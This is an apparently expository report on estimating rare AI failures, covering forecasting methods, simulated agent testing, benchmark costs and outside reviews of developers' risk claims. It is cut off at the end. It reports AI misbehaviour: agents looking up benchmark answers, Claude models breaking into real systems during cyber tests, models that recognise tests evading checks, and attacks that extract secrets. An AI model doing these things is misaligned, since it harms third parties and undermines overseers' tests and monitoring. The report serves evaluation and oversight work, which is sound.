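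None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six factors of ten, about twice as far as in any of their tests. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, because a pattern that holds at observable failure rates may not hold at much lower ones.

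### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on other models and prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They point out that the method can fail if the scores stop following a straight line beyond the test data, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears in real use.

One test used toxic prompts from the public WildChat collection and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts for each of the eleven models were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

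Forty-four prompts is less than half the number Jones and colleagues used in their smallest test, so this comparison is somewhat harsh. But larger tests did not always remove the error. For one small model and a similar measure, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Forecasts of some other quantities, such as the length of a reply, were also too high on average, probably because the line continues past those quantities' upper limits. A developer therefore can't correct for the error by adding a fixed safety margin.

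Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures can be forecast more accurately from a small test. In one experiment, they told a small model to keep a password secret, then sent it prompts designed to extract the password. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time. The researchers repeatedly split their training prompts into a small test set and a large set standing in for deployment, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasts from the first set to the second. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to leak the password.

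This kind of training can damage the model. A version without a safeguard improved the forecasts but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. In early runs with WildChat prompts, the models could no longer answer ordinary questions and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler method kept their answers normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. Because the method alters the model, a developer that used it would have to repeat its other tests.

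### Making rare replies common

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, because sampling enough replies to catch every harmful wording took too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a query produces a harmful reply in any wording, using less computation.

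Testing only one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. Researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama initially looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 replies per request.

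With so many replies, grading errors can accumulate. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one supposed failure for 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that the real false-alarm rate was lower, at most about 1 in 50,000 if the grader was equally accurate for every model. A rate that low would not explain Llama's 74%.

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight:

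weight = (probability of the reply from the original model) / (probability of the same reply from the unsafe version)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies. Suppose the unsafe version gives 400 harmful replies out of 1,000, and each is 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original. Each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.2, and the estimated failure rate of the original model is 0.2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Sampling 1,000 replies from the original would have produced no failures 82% of the time.

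In practice, a few large weights can dominate the estimate when the unsafe version behaves too differently from the original. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by using the unsafe version to generate only the beginning of a reply and the original to finish it. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts on a small set of leading questions. It reduced the number of samples needed most when failures were rare.

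The evidence is weaker for much rarer failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten thousand ordinary samples contain one failure on average, so they can't confirm an estimate of one in a billion. In their comparison for harmful requests, Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the 10,000 samples and treated any estimate below one in a million as one in a million.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) steer sampling towards unusual replies without building an unsafe model. Their experiments concern the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they are weak evidence about safety failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances. It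 also proposes a scoring rule for such estimates, which stays finite when an estimate is zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### A test on 7,725 paraphrases

Angell and colleagues then had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request. It refused four of the 313, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The estimates depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one question about belittling someone because of their gender was 5 in a trillion, but for the most dangerous paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. A developer that tests only one wording of each request could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

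The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If a share F of the test queries has a failure rate at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test queries exceed the threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts closely matched the results for the remaining paraphrases.

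This was an easy test because, with 25 paraphrases of each request and a random split, almost every request had some paraphrases in the test set, about seven or eight on average. The result shows that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can predict responses to new kinds of request. Holding back all 25 paraphrases of some requests would have tested that. The calculation also can't forecast a failure rate higher than any in the test set, because F is then 1 and the forecast is zero. The straight-line method was designed for that case, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates to improve it.

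Importance sampling requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on Claude or ChatGPT. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many more ways to fail.

### New queries and deliberate attackers

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, much as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. This helps with ordinary users, except when the model's new abilities change what they ask for.

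Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical on average and still have very different worst cases, so a developer can't rule out the problem by checking that old and new queries look alike overall. In a deployment of a million queries, the worst case can be very different if just two in a million are of a dangerous kind that never appears in testing. When Schwarzer and Niekum made password forecasts from the mildest type of attack and checked them against other types, the typical error grew from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000.

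The assumption fails for deliberate attackers, because they don't pick queries at random. In the worked example, only one query in a million had a 1 in 340 chance of producing the failure. An attacker who finds that query and sends it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of producing the failure at least once. If the attacker posts the query online, thousands of others can use it, and its share of past traffic no longer predicts how often it will be sent. Attackers can also use software to generate strings that no ordinary user would type. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, using queries that a model wrote from fixed instructions.

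Testers can search for the worst queries, but Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to occur in real use, and may miss others because testers looked in the wrong place. A search also doesn't measure the failure rate for ordinary users, so a developer needs to report its results separately from a forecast based on typical queries.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast after release, using the most dangerous queries in real traffic. The new data would include attackers' latest prompts, though only after someone had tried them.

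## Testing agents in volume before launch

Most companies that use a foundation model did not train it. A bank might connect one to its card-issuing software so that customers can ask an AI agent to replace a lost card. The developer's system card can't show how often the agent will replace a card that nobody lost, because the developer never tested the model with the bank's tools and customers. To find out, the bank can try the agent on real customers, who then suffer from its mistakes, or it can run a large number of simulated conversations first.

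### Simulated customers at Nubank

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank uses simulation to screen changes to its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for two agents. Card Delivery answered questions about cards in the post and could reissue them. Card Management, which replaced it, handles a wider range of requests.

The simulator, Snowglobe, is a product of Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's authors work. It needs a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. A test then has five steps:

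1. Snowglobe plans a mix of requests and writing styles, and creates a customer for each conversation, with a goal and some account details.
2. The simulated customer writes to the agent and responds to whatever the agent says.
3. When the agent calls a tool, Snowglobe intercepts the call and makes up a result that fits the customer's details and any earlier results.
4. The conversation ends when the customer reaches the goal, when the goal proves unreachable, or at a length limit.
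5. Another model grades the conversation on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data.

OpenAI also simulates tools when it tests its coding agent, but it starts from real sessions. Nubank simulates its customers from their first message, so an early mistake by the agent can affect the rest of the conversation, but the test is only as realistic as the simulated customers.

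Simulation caught several faults before any customer encountered them, including failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for reading a model's tool requests. It also helped the team reject bad changes. In Card Management, the team wanted to reduce needless transfers to human staff, which occurred in 22.4% of simulated conversations with the original version. Two manual revisions raised the rate to 34.0%. A later version, revised using simulated examples, lowered it to 16.0%.

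The team compared each revision with the original, and only those that met a preset criterion could go on to a live test. Few system cards describe a rule like this. But the improvement from 22.4% to 16.0% is uncertain. If the team ran 250 conversations per version, as it did for Card Delivery, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 13 percentage points.

The bank also looked for a cheaper or better model by testing 29 configurations of open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one it chose, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did better than the existing GPT-5.2 agent on two of four criteria and about as well on a third. On the fourth, information retrieval, it failed 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team reduced these failures by improving the prompt before trying the model on customers. In the live test, the share of cases that customers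 completed without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

Generating a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average, but most of the engineering work went into connecting the agent to the simulator. Nubank still developed new versions of Card Management in 4.4 days each, compared with 21.2 days for Card Delivery. Some of the gain probably came from experience, since Card Management started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools.

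### Comparison with real conversations

Alcobaça and colleagues checked how realistic the simulation was using four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. For each version, they graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on the same five criteria. The table shows the average failure rate across the criteria.

| Card Delivery version | Simulated customers | Real customers |
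|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its scores correlated at 0.74 with the real ones. This is weak evidence because there were only four versions. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur about 13% of the time.

The simulated rates are also poor forecasts of the real ones. Going from version 1 to version 2 raised the simulated failure rate by 22.5 points and the real rate by only 2.9. Nubank can tolerate errors like this because it uses the simulation to choose which versions to test live, but a company that wanted to predict its number of complaints could not.

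The researchers also tried a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played both the customer and the tools, with similar background information but without Snowglobe's planning. It did worse, putting the version that did best with real customers in last place. A company that quickly writes its own simulator should therefore check it against real conversations before trusting its rankings.

Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words over a whole conversation compared with 19. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message. This simulation could easily miss an agent's problems with customers who type a few words and leave.

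Simulated tools also cannot show whether the real ones work. Suppose the agent orders a replacement card, and the bank's system accepts the order but takes too long to reply. The agent might try again and order a second card. Snowglobe does not test delays, lasting changes to records or other behaviour of the bank's own systems, so engineers have to test these separately.

Before making Card Management generally available in Brazil, Nubank compared it with Card Delivery on randomly assigned customers. The bank's satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.7 points higher with Card Management. The comparison shows that the new agent was better, but not how much simulation contributed, because the new agent could also do more. Measuring simulation's contribution would require a second team to develop the same agent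 without it.

### Testing many models under the same conditions

A company choosing a model would also like results from tests that treated every model alike. Stanford researchers tried to run such tests in 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which covered 30 models and 42 scenarios. It cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Other researchers later found they could reproduce nearly the same ranking with less than a hundredth of the computation.

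Agents are harder to compare because the result depends on the scaffolding as well as the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built common software for running agents, grading them and recording the cost of each run (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours.

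Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffolding cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. Increasing models' reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and some had paid with the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks. The team also found from the transcripts that one airline customer-service agent had real test questions among the examples in its instructions, so they withdrew that agent's results.

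A later audit, Liu's (2026) *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found errors that this search had missed. In the airline test, a general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. Only 51% of its runs received a grade, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. On tasks involving the airline's database, the agent appeared to be 13 percentage points worse than one designed for the benchmark, but the two tied when Liu graded the missing runs. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem and added a warning.

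This would have been easy to notice if the leaderboard had reported the share of runs that reached the grader. A company testing its own agent should report that share too. Otherwise it could reject a good agent because the testing software failed, and the final score would not show why.

Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without changing its name or telling customers, which also makes published agent scores go out of date. Published scores often omit the settings needed to repeat them, and even a company that has every setting may be testing a different model. The company should rerun at least a small test regularly after launch.

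### What 100,000 runs cost

If an agent completes 250 test conversations without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its failure rate. A bank that handles a million conversations a month needs a much lower bound for unauthorised card replacements, so it may want to run 100,000 test conversations.

Airline customer service is probably the nearest public comparison. Using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated a median cost of $0.44 per task, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61. At the median price, 100,000 runs would cost

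100,000 × $0.44 = $44,000

Across the whole range, the bill could be anywhere from $1,000 to $361,000, depending mostly on the model and scaffolding.

More complicated tasks cost more to run. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients, estimates a cost of $1.44 per run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computing tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis. Running all 77 tasks once cost between $285 and $30,581, depending on the model.

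| Type of task | Price per run | 100,000 runs | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, median | $0.44 | $44,000 | Ndzomga |
| Patient advocacy, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.44 | $144,000 | *BABA-Bench* |
| Average of nine agent benchmarks | $1.84 | $184,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Long computing tasks, average | $48.40 | $4.8 million | Li and colleagues |
| Long computing tasks, GPT-6 Astra | $397 | $39.7 million | Li and colleagues |

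The airline price and the nine-benchmark average may be too high. Liu found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 full benchmark passes checked and inflated the total by 36.5%. If the nine-benchmark average was inflated by the same percentage, the corrected bill for 100,000 runs would be about $135,000. The airline bill could be as low as $22,000.

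If an agent fails in 1% of conversations, 10,000 independent runs would be enough to measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, for $4,400 at the airline price. Running 100,000 is worthwhile for rarer failures. If an agent makes an unauthorised replacement once in 10,000 conversations, 10,000 runs have a 37% chance of missing it, while 100,000 runs would produce about ten examples. The runs also have to cover different situations rather than repeat the same 50 tasks 2,000 times.

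Companies also have to repeat tests whenever they change the agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that a single pass through one coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200, and that development may require dozens of passes. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Some methods make testing cheaper, but they suit some purposes better than others. Ndzomga found that using only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The smaller set was much worse at predicting an agent's score, so it could help a company choose between agents but not estimate how often the chosen one will fail. *EarlyEval* saves money by stopping a run once its outcome seems predictable. That works for counting completed tasks, but a stopped run can't reveal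 a harmful action that the agent would have taken later.

Shorter time limits have a similar drawback. In Li and colleagues' tests, 42% of successes came after the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have made several models look much less capable than they were.

Grading can cost more than the runs themselves. Hugging Face gives the example of PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce research papers. One attempt costs about $400, and grading it costs $66 with a small model or about $830 with a stronger one. Customer-service conversations are shorter and easier to grade, but a company should still include grading in its budget.

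### Isolating the test

An agent can do damage during a test if its tools are connected to real systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

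In its later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real. A test therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends blocking internet access by default and checking the block before every evaluation. Testers should also make sure the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt should state what the agent may and may not access, and a monitor should be able to stop the run.

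A bank faces a milder version of the same problem. Its test agent should have no credentials that work on real accounts, even if every tool is supposed to be an imitation. Nubank replaces any tool that can change something with an imitation, but may leave read-only tools connected, such as a search of its help pages. Engineers need to confirm that those tools are read-only.

### People and equipment for a large test

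The 100,000 runs may be fairly easy to arrange. At Nubank's pace of 100 conversations in ten minutes, they would take about a week if the batches ran one after another, or less than a day if ten batches ran at a time. The company also needs engineers to keep the imitated tools consistent with the real ones, since a change to the card system can make an earlier simulation misleading.

Reading 100,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work, so a model has to do most of the grading. People have to check its grades against their own judgements, as Nubank did for its standard criteria. If the model flags 1% of the runs, reading those 1,000 transcripts would take about 83 hours.

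Someone should also read a random sample of the runs that passed. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of them, which takes 25 hours, and finds no missed failures. By the rule of three, the grader could still have missed failures in up to 1% of the passing runs, or 990 conversations. If a missed failure would be serious, the reviewer needs a larger sample or a second grader that checks specifically for that failure.

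Reading transcripts can also expose faults in the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the airline benchmark's tasks had led testers to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed on all five attempts at a task. The paper recommends deciding what to look for before starting. When the concern is a rare and dangerous action, such as deleting a database, the search should flag anything that might qualify, because people can quickly dismiss false alarms.

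Testing agents in volume works only if the transcripts are accurate. Liu found that 68% of the public airline records on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the transcript showed the complete correct solution. Liu recommends labelling every action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's.

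## Outside examination of a developer's claims

A company that tests its own agent can read every transcript, but outsiders can read a developer's transcripts only if the developer lets them. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, the evaluation group that had tested Opus 5.5, review Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran an unreleased OpenAI model against a simulated company network.

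### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment concludes that there was a low risk of catastrophe from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight claims, which come down to roughly this:

- The models are unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed.
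- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would do little expected harm.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, including someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

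Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the third claim, because the company rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden, general misalignment. Four kinds of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. On the basis of any one of these alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

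The four lines of evidence support "very unlikely" only if they would fail for different reasons. If each has a 50% chance of missing a misaligned model and they are independent, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If a model that recognises tests can get past all four, the chance that they all miss it stays at 50%. Butler and Finelli described the same problem with separately written versions of a program. Experience with earlier models seems especially likely to share errors with the current tests, since Anthropic would have used similar tests to decide that the earlier models were safe. The company does list evaluation awareness among the argument's limitations.

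METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material that Anthropic removed before publication. They call their review relatively lightweight.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

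This reason for agreeing may not last. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 100,000. If the next model is capable enough to raise the chance of catastrophe given misalignment to 1 in 100, the overall risk rises to 1 in 1,000, even if the developer trains and tests it equally well. Good evidence that misalignment itself is rare would still be useful for the more capable model.

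Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, people who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

The public version does disclose failures, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its headline from one of them, a lapse that lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists others, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' chains of thought to grading during training. A model trained like this may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

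Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method in response to its feedback, but did not change any conclusion.

The review came 67 days after the report. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A review on this schedule comes too late to delay a model's release, though it can improve the next report.

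### Right conclusions and inadequate evidence

METR had once before judged a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions.

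Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such a mistake can matter in a survey of 20 people, where each answer accounts for five percentage points.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That evidence accumulated after Anthropic had released the model, so someone deciding beforehand whether to release it would have had the survey but not the months of public use without alarming incidents.

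METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is only useful if a developer reaches it while the risk is still low, so Anthropic could be right about the risk and still have failed to recognize that its models had crossed the threshold.

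### The AI Security Institute's network test

AISI's test produced a countable result. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models had to compromise the network without human help. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness.

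| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is very probably higher. It's harder to draw conclusions about other companies' networks, because the test covered only one.

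The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs. That is reasonable if the software crashed, but it would make the model look better than it is if a run ended because the model was making no progress. Readers need to know how many runs were excluded and why they stopped, as with the ungraded runs that Liu found on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A real company might notice and respond to an intrusion during the 15 hours a typical run took.

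AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. A model can meet either of OpenAI's two criteria for that level, one of which is carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy matches this criterion fairly well, except that it had no defenders and gave the models a head start. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra with this rating. The rating made the safeguards much more important, but Zero Energy didn't test them.

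AISI had an easier job than METR in one respect, because twelve successes are strong evidence that a model has an ability, but good behavior in twelve tests is only weak evidence that a model will always behave well.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, roughly a week before its launch, and published the results on 1 December. OpenAI could have used the results in its release decision, but customers could not see them until about two weeks after the launch. Four days were enough to test a model that usually finished a run in 15 hours, especially with several runs at once. If it had been as slow as GPT-6 Astra, four days would have allowed only two typical runs in sequence.

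Model usage for all 12 runs probably cost around $2,000, which is little compared with five months of work on the network. The network has to be built before the developer hands over the model, and it can go out of date quickly. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its earlier, weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Two models now have perfect scores on Zero Energy, so only time and cost can distinguish them.

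### What readers need to know about the evaluators

A reader of either examination needs to know who carried it out and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 earlier works on evaluation and drew up a template for this information, which an evaluator can publish separately or in a model card. The template covers the evaluation's justification, assumptions and limitations, along with six kinds of context. The paper then scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

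| Context | What the reader should learn | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | The kind of access to the model, whether safeguards were on, and the time, computing power and money available | 0.35 |
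| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' access and resources. Three addressed integrity, all of them developers' own reports, and they mostly discussed the terms for people hired to provide human baselines. Outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) produced seven of the 20 reports, and all seven of these scored zero for integrity, although independence is the main reason to use an outside evaluator.

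None of the reports stated which changes, such as further training, new tools or a different use of the model, would make its findings out of date. A buyer reading AISI's results for a pre-release model would want to know how much OpenAI could change the model before the results no longer applied.

The scores are coarse and, like STREAM's, measure only the reporting. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time that small evaluators may not have, and that readers can't easily check whether the disclosures are true.

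METR's reviews from autumn 2026 begin with the kind of information that was missing, such as what access METR had and what rights Anthropic had over the text.

### Confidential access and public disclosure

Even preparing material for an outsider can expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

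Reading the 9.2 million suspicious transcripts at five minutes each would take a team of six about 64 years, so outside evaluators have to rely heavily on the developer's tools. They can check samples and test how well the search works, but they can't repeat it by hand.

Under an arrangement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The details are in a Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this arrangement and did not have the same access.

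Giving up the veto is a real improvement, even though Anthropic didn't use it in October. A developer with a veto could suppress a review without anyone outside knowing. An evaluator that expects a veto might also soften its criticism, although METR's phrase "far from adequate" suggests that it did not.

Giving outside examiners more access doesn't necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts' opinions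 would have been especially valuable for this reason, but they couldn't form them without seeing the evidence.

Confidentiality isn't always this limiting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. In November METR was at least allowed to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which helps readers tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

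Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR hasn't earned trust as a check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

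People also move between Anthropic and METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. Someone who knows how Anthropic trains and monitors its models will probably notice problems that an outsider would miss. METR could keep this benefit and reduce the conflict of interest by having former employees explain the systems while others judge their old team's work.

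METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties haven't led it to approve Anthropic's claims automatically. But Anthropic chose to allow that criticism, so the criticism can't settle Gyges's point about authority. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed described the same weakness across the field: outsiders get access to private models only if developers agree, and commercial pressure to release quickly shortens testing. The experts also wanted guidance on testing times to be agreed in advance, when an evaluator can still ask for more than four days.

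## What the law requires developers to document and test

METR and AISI could examine Anthropic's evidence and OpenAI's unreleased model only because the companies agreed. A law can require such access, or require developers to publish particular test results. The European Union and California have laws in force for developers of foundation models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for seeing models before release.

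None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate. The table shows how close the rules already in force come to requiring the information a reader would need to judge a failure rate.

| Rules | Test results | Uncertainty | Repeatable method | Result that stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most models | In the law's wording, but not on the official form | No | No | None |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Yes | No | "Standardised protocols and tools" | None |
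| EU Code of Practice (voluntary), largest models | Yes | Developer must leave a margin for it | Yes | Developer sets its own |
| California | Summary, for catastrophic risks only | No | No | Developer describes its own thresholds |

### What European developers have to write down

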